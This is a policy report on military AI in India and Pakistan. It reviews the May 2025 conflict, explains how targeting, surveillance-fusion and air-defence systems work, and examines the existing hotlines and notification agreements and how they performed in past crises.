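# Talks and incident channels on military AI between India and Pakistan

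## Background: the two states and their military AI

India and Pakistan are neighbouring states in South Asia that have disputed Kashmir since both became independent in 1947. The Line of Control, a military line rather than an agreed border, divides Kashmir between them. Both states have nuclear weapons. Both also use or are building military AI, which is software that uses machine learning or similar methods for military tasks such as surveillance, target identification, air defence or drone guidance. Neither government has announced talks with the other about military AI.

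Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. India can deliver them by aircraft, land-based missile and submarine, while Pakistan is still testing its sea-based weapons. Both states also field dual-capable systems, which are missiles, aircraft or bases that can be used for either conventional or nuclear missions. An army cannot tell whether an incoming dual-capable missile carries a conventional or nuclear warhead, and it may unintentionally damage the other side's nuclear force if it bombs a dual-capable base.

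The short distances between the two countries leave little time to respond to a missile. The Pakistani city of Lahore lies about 25 kilometres from the border. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers roughly a kilometre a second, so it crosses 300 kilometres in five minutes. In that time, officers have to detect it, identify it, reach a political leader and get an answer. In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the analyst Sahar Khan warns that commanders in a fast exchange might have only seconds to verify a threat.

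### The conflict of May 2025

The two states last fought in May 2025. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the fighting the worst direct military violence between them since the Kargil War of 1999. India named its campaign Operation Sindoor, and Pakistan named its counter-attack Operation Bunyanum Marsoos.

Indian and Pakistani accounts of the May 2025 crisis differ on almost every detail. The Wire, an Indian news site, compiled a chronology from Indian government briefings, and Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, gives an Indian academic's account. Dawn's *Pakistan-India escalation* (2025), a newspaper summary, follows the Pakistani military's account, and BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) records that Pakistan denied any part in the attack that began the crisis. The Stimson Center's *Four Days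 in May* (2025) is the most careful early attempt to test the claims against outside evidence. It is a working paper published eighteen days after the fighting stopped, and its author expected to revise it.

| Date | Event | Indian version | Pakistani version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir | Pakistan orchestrated the attack through a front for the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba | Pakistan had no part in it, and it was a false flag operation |
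| 23–24 April | India suspends the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two states share | The suspension answers the attack | Any diversion of water would be an act of war |
| 7 May, after midnight | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir | The strikes killed over 100 terrorists and hit no military targets | The strikes killed 40 civilians, 15 of them children |
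| 7 May, next hours | The two air forces fight, apparently without crossing into each other's airspace | India neither confirms nor denies losing aircraft, and all its pilots are safe | Pakistan shot down five Indian jets (Dawn) or six (a later official claim) |
| 8–9 May | Both sides send drones and exchange fire across the Line of Control | Air defences stopped the Pakistani attacks | Pakistani attacks hit Indian bases and radars |
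| 10 May | India strikes Pakistani air bases, Pakistan fires ballistic missiles, and the fighting stops | India hit eight bases between 8 and 10 May (Sareen), then paused operations without a formal ceasefire | India hit three bases, and a ceasefire followed US mediation at 4:30 pm |

The Stimson Center finds support for the loss of up to four Indian planes, which partly backs Pakistan's account. It doubts India's figure of 100 dead terrorists, because Pakistan had ample warning and had reportedly reduced the number of people at likely targets. It also finds almost no observable damage to Indian forces after 7 May, although Indian officials have acknowledged some at four installations. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion about the Pahalgam attack, even though India had released little evidence tying Pakistan to the group.

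For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and each used drones to attack the other rather than only for surveillance or smuggling. India's choice of targets may be the most worrying detail for anyone thinking about AI and misread intentions. Kristensen and Korda assess that some of the air and missile bases India struck have nuclear missions. They also judge that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Even so, that restraint depended on Pakistani officers quickly and correctly interpreting the strikes on those bases.

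### How the systems work

Officials use two phrases to describe human control. A person "in the loop" usually means that a machine cannot act until someone approves, and a person "on the loop" that it acts unless someone stops it. Bhattacharjya (2026), in *The future in the present*, a long magazine report on AI in the Indian military, instead explains both phrases as ways for people to improve a machine's performance, which leaves out the power to stop it. So two delegations could agree on a sentence containing either phrase and mean different things by it.

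A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes assessments or targets, while a person formally makes the decision. It compares drone video, radar returns, satellite images and intercepted signals with stored records of what equipment looks like and where units have been. It then lists probable matches, which an officer accepts or rejects. An Indian officer has described one such system, which the army used for targeting in May 2025. According to a commentary in South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, the system compared live data with 26 years of archived intelligence on Pakistani army units, including their radio emissions, equipment locations and patterns of movement. The officer said it was 94 per cent accurate.

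A person is formally in the loop here, but people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a problem known as automation bias. The same commentary cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds verifying each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. In 20 seconds, an officer can perhaps check that a proposal looks reasonable, but cannot search the archive and find out that the launcher moved away last year.

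Surveillance fusion happens a step earlier. A radar, a drone camera and a listening post may each detect the same truck and report it slightly differently. Fusion software matches the reports that probably belong to one object, labels the object and places it on a shared map. People use the map to decide what to do, but they generally do not see where the sensors disagreed, so an error at this stage is hard to catch later.

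Fusion can also cause trouble when it works well. Khan argues in the APLN commentary that a state which believes its rival can track its mobile missiles and command posts may fear losing them at the start of a war, and may feel pressure to act first. It may feel this pressure even if the rival's system is less capable than it believes.

Human operators have the least time to decide in automated air defence. Radars detect an object, and software classifies it by speed, height, radar reflection and any identification signal. The software then ranks it against other threats and pairs it with a gun or missile. Depending on the setting, an operator approves each shot or supervises while the system fires. Armies want the supervised setting, which is faster, because a swarm of cheap drones can present more targets than a crew can consider one at a time. According to Khan, this can go wrong if the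 radar misclassifies an object, a signal is spoofed, or a drone swarm produces a misleading picture.

India's system of this type is Akashteer. Another South Asian Voices commentary, on AI and surveillance in the two air forces, describes it as fully AI-powered and autonomous and reports India's claim that it stopped Pakistani drones in May 2025. This is an analyst's description rather than a technical specification, and it does not establish whether an operator approved each engagement, which a Pakistani counterpart would want to know. The commentary adds that air-defence networks now pass their tracks to aircraft and ground units that carry out strikes, so a system built for defence can support an attack.

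AI can also be used in drones and loitering munitions. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. AI can help such a weapon navigate when an enemy jams its satellite signal, recognise a type of target, or keep formation with others. Human control varies more with these weapons than with other uses of military AI, from a pilot steering by remote link the whole way to someone choosing an area and a class of target before launch and having no further say. Jamming can also shift a weapon from remote control towards autonomy in mid-flight, if its designers allowed for that.

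India has bought Israeli Heron and Harop drones, and Pakistan has used Turkish Bayraktar TB2s and Chinese CH-4s. But many drones need no machine learning, and public accounts of the May 2025 conflict seldom establish which ones used it. It is sometimes unclear who launched a drone, particularly where armed groups also fly them.

### What India has disclosed

India has built its military AI institutions publicly. A defence ministry task force reported on military AI in 2018. In 2019 an executive order created the Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, and the Defence AI Project Agency, which promotes adoption across the services. Bhattacharjya reports that by 2022 the state's defence research organisation had made more than 75 AI products, and the government had promised each of the three services ₹100 crore a year (about $12 million) for AI. This is far less than the $2–3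 billion a year she cites as a minimum estimate for China. One of the army's own products is the "silent sentry", a robot that moves along a rail on the fence facing Pakistan. It detects people and recognises faces, either under remote control or by itself within set limits.

After May 2025 the Indian army drew up an AI roadmap. The first South Asian Voices commentary describes it as a plan to integrate AI tools into operations over the following year, and the second as a plan for tools that quickly process large volumes of battlefield information. India has published no defence AI strategy that would show how the roadmap fits into a wider policy.

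The plainest official statements date from January 2026, when India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, told his annual news conference that "we need AI practically everywhere". Later that month Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, who heads the army's information systems, told Bhattacharjya that AI currently supports decisions, analysis and staff work under full human control. He described Sama Drishti, a tool that lets commanders query operational and intelligence data in ordinary language, and plans for about 100 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on isolated army networks. He said that the army keeps people in or on the loop, and added, "Fully autonomous combat roles and delayering of decision-making is in progress."

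It is unclear how much to infer from that last sentence, which may refer to research, a reorganisation of staff work, or weapons. But it fits poorly with the promise of full human control, and an Indian delegation should expect a question about it.

The evidence for what AI did in May 2025 is weaker. The officer's account of the targeting system is an official acknowledgement, though it reached the public second-hand. Dwivedi has praised the army's "kill chain", the connection from sensor to weapon, but the remark as Bhattacharjya quotes it does not mention AI, and she reports the use of AI to predict Pakistani behaviour only as something people believe. Sareen goes further and calls Indian AI pivotal in limiting casualties and avoiding uncontrolled escalation. He relies mostly on press reports from the weeks after a conflict in which both governments declared victory, and these are far from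 enough to show what AI contributed.

India has disclosed very little about AI in its nuclear forces. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) finds that official Indian releases deal mainly with uncrewed systems for border security and conventional war. She also finds signs that AI is used to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles, a role far removed from launch decisions. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in the nuclear command systems of all nine nuclear-armed states serves mainly support functions such as maintenance and training. Khan notes that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for autonomous nuclear decisions. India told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential.

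### What Pakistan has disclosed

Pakistan has disclosed less about its military AI than India has. The Pakistan Air Force runs a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, but one South Asian Voices commentary dates its founding to 2020 and the other dates its inauguration to 2022. The first describes the centre's work as automated threat recognition, data fusion and electronic warfare. It finds no sign that the centre shares operational systems or live data with China, which some in India suspect it does. The army's cyber command reportedly counts AI among its priorities. No published account comparable to Chhibber's interview explains how a Pakistani system supports a targeting decision or who approves it.

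The best official evidence of Pakistan's military use of AI is Golden Eagle (which some commentators wrongly call "Gold Eagle"), an air exercise held in February 2026. Two state outlets reported it, in Radio Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command* (2026) and APP's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Air Command’s area*. The reports use nearly the same words, which APP credits to the military's press office, so they count as one source. The exercise focused on "AI-enabled, net-centric operations", with crewed aircraft working alongside strike drones and loitering munitions under a single command centre in Islamabad. The release does not identify which functions used AI or what the people in the command centre had to approve.

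Later that month the air chief announced a "home-grown multi-domain Kill Chain", according to ARY News' *PAF establishes unique home-grown multi-domain 'Kill Chain'* (2026). Staff officers can run a kill chain by radio, so the phrase alone is not evidence of AI.

Sareen finds no conclusive evidence that Pakistan made widespread use of AI in the 2025 fighting. That may be right, but so little information is public that outsiders would struggle to tell heavy use from light use. Pakistan has said far more about how military AI should be regulated than about its own systems. It has argued for binding international limits on lethal autonomous weapons, while India prefers non-binding norms.

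### Terms for the talks

Discussions of how the two sides might manage these systems use a further set of terms:

- A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed step, such as advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces.
- The Director General of Military Operations (DGMO) is the senior army officer on each side who answers the military hotline.
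- An AI-related incident is an event that one side could take for hostile intent and in which an AI-supported system may have misidentified, misdirected or acted beyond its orders. A loitering munition that crosses the Line of Control after losing its link would qualify.
- An incident channel is a standing line with named people, agreed triggers and agreed message contents, which the two sides use to report and explain a dangerous event.
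- Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when someone collected it, and who changed or checked it.
- Documented human authorisation is a record made at the time that shows which person approved a use of force, on what information and under what authority.
- Verification covers the ways one side can check that the other's statement or promise is true.
- Track 1 talks take place between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with private persons, and Track 2 talks involve private persons only.

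## The channels and notification agreements already in place

India and Pakistan have five kinds of direct line, and five agreements that require each country to notify the other or refrain from certain actions. A sixth document, the Lahore memorandum of 1999, prepared the ground for two of those agreements. The five agreements date from 1988 to 2007, and none mentions drones, software or AI. They therefore apply to an AI-related incident only if it also involves something they cover, such as an airspace violation or an accident with a nuclear weapon.

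### The direct lines

The oldest and busiest hotline connects the DGMOs. The two armies set it up after their 1971 war. According to Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025), it is a fixed, encrypted landline between army headquarters in New Delhi and Pakistan's General Headquarters in Rawalpindi. Only the DGMOs or authorised senior officers may use it, and only from the DGMOs' offices. The encryption claim may be worth checking, because *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), a Stimson Center policy memo, recommended that the two states encrypt their hotlines.

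As of May 2025, officers normally spoke every Tuesday and called at any hour in an emergency. Pathania (2021), in *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan*, dates the weekly calls to 1990, lists a memorandum on resuming them in 1993, and writes that the two sides called more often, when they needed to, after the Lahore summit of 1999. Most calls concern firing, infiltration attempts and drone activity along the Line of Control. *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Sethi, 2024) recounts that the DGMOs also used the line in October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather, and in 2021 to restore the ceasefire. These officers are used to discussing drones and stray aircraft, so a message about a drone that had lost its link and crossed the Line of Control would not seem odd to them.

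Both DGMOs are army officers, and none of the agreements creates a line between the two air forces. Under the 1991 airspace agreement, urgent messages about flight safety go over the telephone line between the army headquarters. If an air force battery fired by mistake, its commanders would have to go through their own army to reach the other side quickly.

Local commanders have their own lines. Pathania lists four, supervised by company commanders, in the Poonch–Rawalakot, Tangdhar, Uri and Mendhar sectors of the Line of Control. She mentions no weekly schedule, and officers use the lines when something happens nearby, such as a person crossing the Line of Control. Commanders have also used them in calmer moments, according to Sethi. They coordinated movements through five crossing points after the 2005 earthquake, and in 2014 they arranged the return of an Indian border officer whom a river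 had swept into Pakistan. Company commanders can deal with a small drone that comes down in a field, but they are unlikely to know whether a targeting system in a distant headquarters made an error.

The prime ministers have had a hotline since 1989. Sethi describes its use as patchy, with known calls early in the 1999 Kargil conflict and little public evidence of use since.

In June 2004 the governments agreed on a line between their foreign secretaries, the career diplomats who head the foreign ministries, to prevent misunderstandings and reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Sethi describes it as a line between foreign ministers, but the 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents, a more reliable source, names the foreign secretaries. It has no regular calls like the Tuesday ones. The Stimson Center memo counts it as the most important confidence-building measure in a crisis but finds no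 known case of its use in one. Akhtar (2024), in *Pakistan*, a short paper on crisis communications from a Pakistani perspective, calls it "near-defunct".

The last line connects the Indian Coast Guard with the Pakistan Maritime Security Agency. The governments signed the arrangement in Islamabad in 2005, on the same day as the agreement on missile tests. *Pak It Up*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the line as a way to help enforce territorial waters. It is unclear how often the two agencies call each other. Both are maritime law-enforcement bodies, so the line would be an awkward way to send a message about a naval drone or a warship's air-defence system.

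### The pledge not to attack nuclear installations

The oldest of the five agreements is also the one both governments have carried out most reliably. *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), as reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, bars each state from undertaking, encouraging or taking part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. It defines installations to include power and research reactors; fuel fabrication, enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing plants; other sites with nuclear fuel or materials "in any form"; and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material.

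Each side must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations on 1 January every year and whenever there is a change. The agreement entered into force on 27 January 1991 (Akhtar and Neog 2024, *Through the Sands of Time*), and the first exchange followed on 1 January 1992. The text has no expiry date or withdrawal clause.

The agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations is still operating. *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026) counts the exchange of 1 January 2026 as the 35th in a row, and *Pakistan, India swap lists of nuclear sites, prisoners* (Syed, 2026) carries the Pakistani Foreign Office's confirmation. The exchanges continued even though Pakistan, after the Pahalgam attack, claimed the right to hold all its bilateral agreements with India in abeyance, in a statement quoted in *India, Pak uphold pact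 on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* (The Tribune). That claim also applies to every other agreement in this section, and most of them have no yearly event that would show whether Pakistan acted on it.

The agreement's wording leaves unclear which sites it covers. Read literally, "materials in any form" could include a store of nuclear warheads, but the Stimson Center memo cites analysts who assume that the lists omit some sites, especially those connected with weapons. The Tribune describes the agreement as a pledge about civilian infrastructure, although the word "civilian" does not appear in the text. So one cannot assume that the pledge protects a dual-capable air base.

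Another difficulty is that the word "attack" appears only in the agreement's title, while the operative clause refers to "any action". The Stimson memo reads this phrase as broad enough to include sabotage and state-sponsored cyber-attacks, though the negotiators did not have these in mind, and warns that the two governments could interpret it differently.

The agreement's phrase "aimed at" is probably a problem for military AI because it requires a purpose. If a targeting system mistook a reactor building for a command post, the state that fired could argue that it had aimed at the command post and so had not broken the agreement. The agreement sets out no procedure for settling that dispute, or even for reporting the event.

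### The two agreements of April 1991

On 6 April 1991 the foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan signed an agreement on military exercises and another on airspace. Both were meant to come into force once the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification, and neither has an expiry date.

The exercises agreement has the stated purpose of preventing a crisis "due to misreading of the other side's intentions". The text in *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Advance Notice of Military Exercises* (1991), from the PA-X database of peace agreements, sorts exercises by size. Each side must send written notice through diplomatic channels before units leave their permanent locations:

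| Exercise | Notice |
|---|---|
| Air exercise at regional command level or above | 15 days |
| Exercise by an army division, or by six or more large warships that enter the other side's exclusive economic zone | 30 days |
| Exercise by a corps (two or more divisions) | 60 days |
| Exercise at army level | 90 days |

A state that moves a division or more to within 150 kilometres of the border for internal security should give two days' notice where possible. If the movement is immediate, it may pass the information over the army hotline. Paragraph 9 entitles each side to "timely clarification" from the other about the size, direction and duration of an exercise. Few other provisions in these texts give a government the right to ask a question, and a drafter could borrow the phrase.

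The thresholds are defined by formations and ships, so a large trial of autonomous drones could fall below all of them. Even for exercises above the thresholds, the notice must include little detail. Pakistan's Golden Eagle exercise of February 2026 took place in the area of its Southern Air Command. If it counted as a regional command exercise, Pakistan had to give India fifteen days' notice, but the notice had to state only the type and level of exercise, the general area and the planned duration. Pakistan could have met that requirement without mentioning AI, strike drones or loitering munitions.

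It is hard to tell how well the two armies have complied. Pathania writes that they have often failed to give notice, but her two examples, the Indian exercise Brasstacks in 1987 and the Pakistani exercise Zarb-e-Momin in 1989, both predate the agreement. They help explain why the governments wanted it, but they are not evidence of breaches.

The airspace agreement is the closest thing the two states have to an incident-reporting rule for aircraft. Article 1 of the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* (PA-X, 1991) obliges both sides to prevent violations. If an inadvertent one occurs, the side responsible must see that it is "promptly investigated" and must inform the other air force's headquarters of the result "without delay, through diplomatic channels". Article 1 requires no earlier message, such as a warning while the object is still in the air.

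Article 2 keeps combat aircraft at least 10 kilometres from the other side's airspace, or 5 kilometres if they fly from one of eight named bases near the border, four on each side. Unarmed transport aircraft and helicopters may come as close as 1,000 metres. Article 4 calls for prior notice of any special air activity close to the border, even if the aircraft keep to these distances. Under Article 5, urgent flight-safety messages go over the army line.

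The agreement's application to drones depends on how it is read. It defines combat aircraft as fighters, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft, jet military trainers and armed helicopters. A surveillance drone does the work of a reconnaissance aircraft, so the 10-kilometre limit arguably applies to it. An armed drone is harder to classify, and a loitering munition, which combines features of an aircraft and a missile, is harder still. Article 1 is broader because it refers to violations in general and does not use the list. I expect a lawyer for the injured side would rely on Article 1, and a lawyer for the other side would reply that the preamble mentions only the aircraft of the two air forces. Practice slightly supports the broad reading, since Pathania discusses the shooting down of drones along the Line of Control, including a Pakistani quadcopter in October 2020, under the heading of violations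 of this agreement.

An older case shows how much can depend on an aircraft's category. On 10 August 1999 India shot down a Pakistani Atlantique, a naval patrol aircraft. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power think tank, says radar detected the aircraft at 10:51 and tracked it to the border at 10:54, and accuses it of breaching the 10-kilometre margin at least twice. CAPSS describes the margin as a rule for all aircraft except helicopters. But the agreement also lets unarmed transport aircraft fly much closer, so the charge holds only if the Atlantique was a reconnaissance or other combat aircraft. The two governments would have the same dispute over a drone, and in 1999 there were three minutes between the aircraft's detection and its arrival at the border.

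### From the Lahore memorandum to notice of missile tests

The governments signed the Lahore memorandum on 21 February 1999, nine months after both had tested nuclear weapons. In the accompanying Lahore Declaration, they pledged to take immediate steps to reduce the risk of "accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons", as quoted in an overview by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The declaration also committed them to discuss their nuclear doctrines as a step towards further confidence-building measures.

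These were mostly promises to do more work, and the work stopped almost at once. According to the Stimson Center memo, the Kargil conflict of 1999 and the military standoff of 2001–2002 held up negotiations until a new dialogue began in 2004. That dialogue produced the foreign secretaries' line and the agreements of 2005 and 2007, and both agreements open by recalling the Lahore memorandum. The memorandum's practical value today is that a government could use it as a mandate to discuss AI and accidental nuclear use, presenting the subject as unfinished business from Lahore rather than as a new category of talks.

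The 2005 agreement is narrow and easy to apply. It requires each side to give notice of flight tests of "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missiles", according to the text in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012). Ballistic missiles burn their engines early and then coast along an arc, so the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft. The notice must arrive through the foreign offices and High Commissions (the two states' embassies) at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, and planned impact areas at least 70 kilometres.

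The standard form attached to the agreement is short. The sender fills in the dates and confirms that the launch site, impact area and trajectory comply with the distance limits. The form has no space for the missile's name or range, and the recipient must keep the notice confidential. Two governments that distrust each other can apparently accept a duty to report if they have to disclose so little.

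The missile test notification agreement renews automatically every five years unless either country decides otherwise. If neither has, it last renewed in 2025 and runs until 2030. Both governments usually notify each other of tests. India did not do so for its 2016 test of a submarine-launched missile, although the agreement covers sea-launched missiles. Accounts conflict about short-range missiles, which the text does not exempt. Article 8 also requires annual consultations, but these seem unlikely to have taken place as planned, since the two states had held no official nuclear dialogue for about a decade, according to the 2024 Stimson memo.

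The largest exclusion is the cruise missile. South Asian Voices (2024) explains that by 2005 both sides regarded ballistic missiles as mainly nuclear weapons and were also developing or operating cruise missiles. Pakistan went on to field nuclear-capable cruise missiles, while Indian analysts maintain that India's are non-nuclear. The same analysis, which the Stimson Center also published as *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*, concludes that India would undermine this position if it accepted the ballistic missile rule for cruise missiles. A list of AI systems could meet the same resistance, because a government that lists a system concedes something about what the system does.

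On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan. The Stimson memo argues that Pakistan could have been better prepared for the accident if the 2005 agreement had covered cruise missiles. I doubt this. According to India's statement, quoted in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball 2022), the cause was a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. India had planned no test, so it would have had no notice to send. Advance notice can make planned launches less alarming, but an AI-related incident is by definition unplanned.

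### The 2007 agreement on nuclear weapon accidents

The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* is the closest of all the texts to an incident channel. Article 2 obliges the parties to notify each other "immediately in the event of any accident relating to nuclear weapons" under their control. The duty covers accidents that could create a risk of radioactive fallout with adverse consequences for both sides, or of nuclear war between them. A second paragraph narrows it to accidents that could release radiation across borders on a significant scale or have a "security implication for the other Party".

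The remaining articles supply much of what an incident channel needs. Each side must act to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions (Article 3). If the accident is likely to affect the other side, the side that had the accident must send relevant information at once. The parties are to use the foreign secretaries' and DGMO hotlines, or any other link they agree on, for the "transmission of, or request for, urgent information" (Article 4), so a side that sees something strange may ask about it. Neither may pass what it learns to a third country without the other's consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is concerned (Article 5). The agreement does not define "immediately" in hours or list what a message must contain.

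The present status of the agreement signed on 21 February 2007 is uncertain. Unlike the missile-test agreement, it does not renew automatically. Under Article 8, it lasts five years and can be extended for further five-year terms "upon agreement by the Parties". Dawn reported that India and Pakistan extended it from 21 February 2012 after officials recommended this at expert-level talks. Five years later Pakistan proposed another extension, and Dawn reported that India accepted in a diplomatic note. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), gave the new term as 2017 to 2022, and the High Commission of India in Islamabad confirmed that the previous term had run to 20 February 2017.

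By the same count, the last announced term ended on 20 February 2022. There is no known public announcement of a third extension or statement that the agreement lapsed. The governments may have extended it quietly by exchanging notes, and the Stimson memo still treated it as an existing commitment in 2024. But both governments publicised the extensions of 2012 and 2017, so their silence in 2022 is a reason to doubt that they extended it again. Anyone citing the agreement as in force should first get written confirmation from both foreign ministries. If it has lapsed, the hotlines still exist, but the two countries no longer have an express duty to use them to report an accident.

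The BrahMos accident came seventeen days after that term ended. Even with an extension, the text probably would not have applied. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Flying Under The Radar*, notes that a US Air Force intelligence centre lists the BrahMos as conventional and that no public evidence shows it can carry a nuclear weapon. Pakistan could reasonably have replied that an unexplained missile creates a risk of nuclear war whatever it carries, but Article 2 requires an accident "relating to nuclear weapons", and a conventional missile that strays because of a fault is not obviously one.

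### Four events the texts might have to cover

The BrahMos case suggests testing the agreements as a set by checking whether any of them would require one country to contact the other after an event that military AI could plausibly cause. A stray cruise missile and a stray armed drone raise the questions of definition described above.

The existing agreements cover an automated air-defence shot at a civil aircraft less well. The airspace agreement regulates military aircraft and has no rules on when a ground battery may fire. Article 5 is the only provision that might apply, since the destruction of an airliner is surely a matter of flight safety. But that article covers how to make contact, and it does not require the side that fired to explain how its software classified the aircraft or who approved the shot.

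The last event is a cyber intrusion by an AI agent. The 1988 pledge could apply if a state sent the agent to damage a nuclear installation. Applying it would be much harder if the agent was instructed only to collect information but damaged a plant's control system anyway, because no one in government intended the damage. The 2007 agreement would apply only if the intrusion led to a nuclear weapon accident, and the duty to notify would then fall mainly on the state whose weapon was involved. The state that launched the agent, and probably knew more about the cause, could argue that it had nothing to report.

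The table leaves out the exercises agreement and the Lahore memorandum because neither creates a reporting duty that clearly fits any of the four. The 2007 column applies only if that agreement is still in force.

| Event | 1988 non-attack pledge | 1991 airspace agreement | 2005 missile-test agreement | 2007 accidents agreement | Where nothing clearly applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cruise missile strays over the border | No | Arguable under Article 1: investigate, then report the result | No: planned ballistic missile tests only | Probably not: the accident must relate to nuclear weapons | A duty to warn the other side at once |
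| Armed drone strays over the border | No | Probably under Article 1; the 10 km limit applies only if the drone counts as a combat aircraft | No | No | A duty to warn at once, and any duty concerning drones that armed groups launch |
| Automated air defence fires at a civil aircraft | No | At most Article 5: urgent contact on flight safety | No | No | A duty to explain the shot or preserve the records |
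| AI agent intrudes into a computer network | Only if the state aimed to damage a nuclear installation | No | No | Only if a nuclear weapon accident follows | Spying, intrusion into military networks, and damage that the agent's operators did not order |

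## How the channels performed in past crises

India and Pakistan had working telephone lines in every crisis since 1999 but used them unevenly. Their officers talked throughout the Kargil conflict of 1999 and agreed over the DGMO hotline to end the May 2025 fighting. But when an Indian missile accidentally flew into Pakistan in March 2022, India apparently did not call Pakistan. That accident is the closest precedent for a technical failure in an AI-supported weapon, although no investigator has blamed AI for it or for any of the other events.

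| Case | Did a line exist? | Did anyone use it? | Did the other side believe the message? | Did it change events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Yes | Yes, both the DGMOs and the prime ministers | India doubted Pakistan's early statements | It helped the armies carry out a withdrawal that politicians had already decided on |
| Hoax call, 2008 | Yes | Unclear how the hoaxer got through | Yes, for a time, though it was false | It raised the risk of war |
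| Pulwama and Balakot, 2019 | Yes | Not the prime ministers; two security chiefs reportedly talked | Apparently | Disputed |
| Missile accident, 2022 | Yes | Probably not | Pakistan rejected India's later public explanation as incomplete | No: Pakistan held back on its own assessment |
| May 2025 | Yes | Yes, on 10 May at the latest | Enough to stop the fighting | Yes, but the two sides disagree about the US part |

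### Kargil, 1999

In 1999 Pakistani forces occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control near Kargil, and India fought to push them out. It was the first crisis after both states had openly tested nuclear weapons. Sethi, citing the memoir of General V.P. Malik, then India's army chief, writes that the Indian side chose to keep using the DGMO hotline and informed the Cabinet Committee.

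The Indians did not believe much of what they heard at first. According to Malik, the Pakistani side feigned ignorance of the intrusion, then spoke of wanting to defuse the situation once India began using air power. The calls were still useful, because Indian commanders could infer from the change of tone that Pakistan was looking for a way out. Malik led the Indian army, so his reading of Pakistani motives calls for some caution.

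Prime Minister Vajpayee also telephoned his counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, more than once early in the conflict to convey India's assessment and actions. Malik found the DGMO hotline particularly useful later, when the two armies had to coordinate the Pakistani withdrawal. The DGMOs could arrange a withdrawal only after political leaders had decided on one.

### The hoax call of 2008

A telephone call can also make a crisis worse if the caller is an impostor. Saima Sial, an analyst writing on the blog of the Pakistani think tank CISS, describes a call to Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, after gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008. The caller claimed to be Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, and threatened military retaliation. Sial writes that the call nearly brought the two countries to the brink of war before anyone identified it as a fake.

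Sethi describes a hoax call supposedly from the Indian prime minister to his Pakistani counterpart, but Sial's more specific account gives a different supposed caller and recipient. Neither explains how the caller got through, how long the deception lasted or who exposed it. The phrase "the brink of war" may be too strong. Sethi writes more cautiously that the situation risked getting out of hand because the two states had no predictable procedures for communicating.

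A single return call might have exposed the hoax if Pakistan had required officials to treat any telephone threat as unconfirmed until one of them rang back on a known line. The 2008 hoaxer succeeded without voice cloning, though Sial reasonably worries that it would now make such a call more convincing.

### Pulwama and Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 26 February India bombed what it called a militant training camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan. The two air forces fought the next day, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. The essay *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* puts most of the military action within about 48 hours.

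The prime ministers' hotline was available, but Sethi is certain that neither leader used it, and writes that Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, conveyed his wish to talk to Narendra Modi through diplomats instead. According to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post's *Kashmir conflict*, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, called Asim Munir, the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, over a secure line on the evening after the pilot's capture. He reportedly told Munir that India would not back off its campaign against militants and was prepared to escalate. An Indian government official and a Western diplomat described the call, and a Pakistani minister and another Western diplomat separately described a specific Indian threat to fire six missiles at targets in Pakistan.

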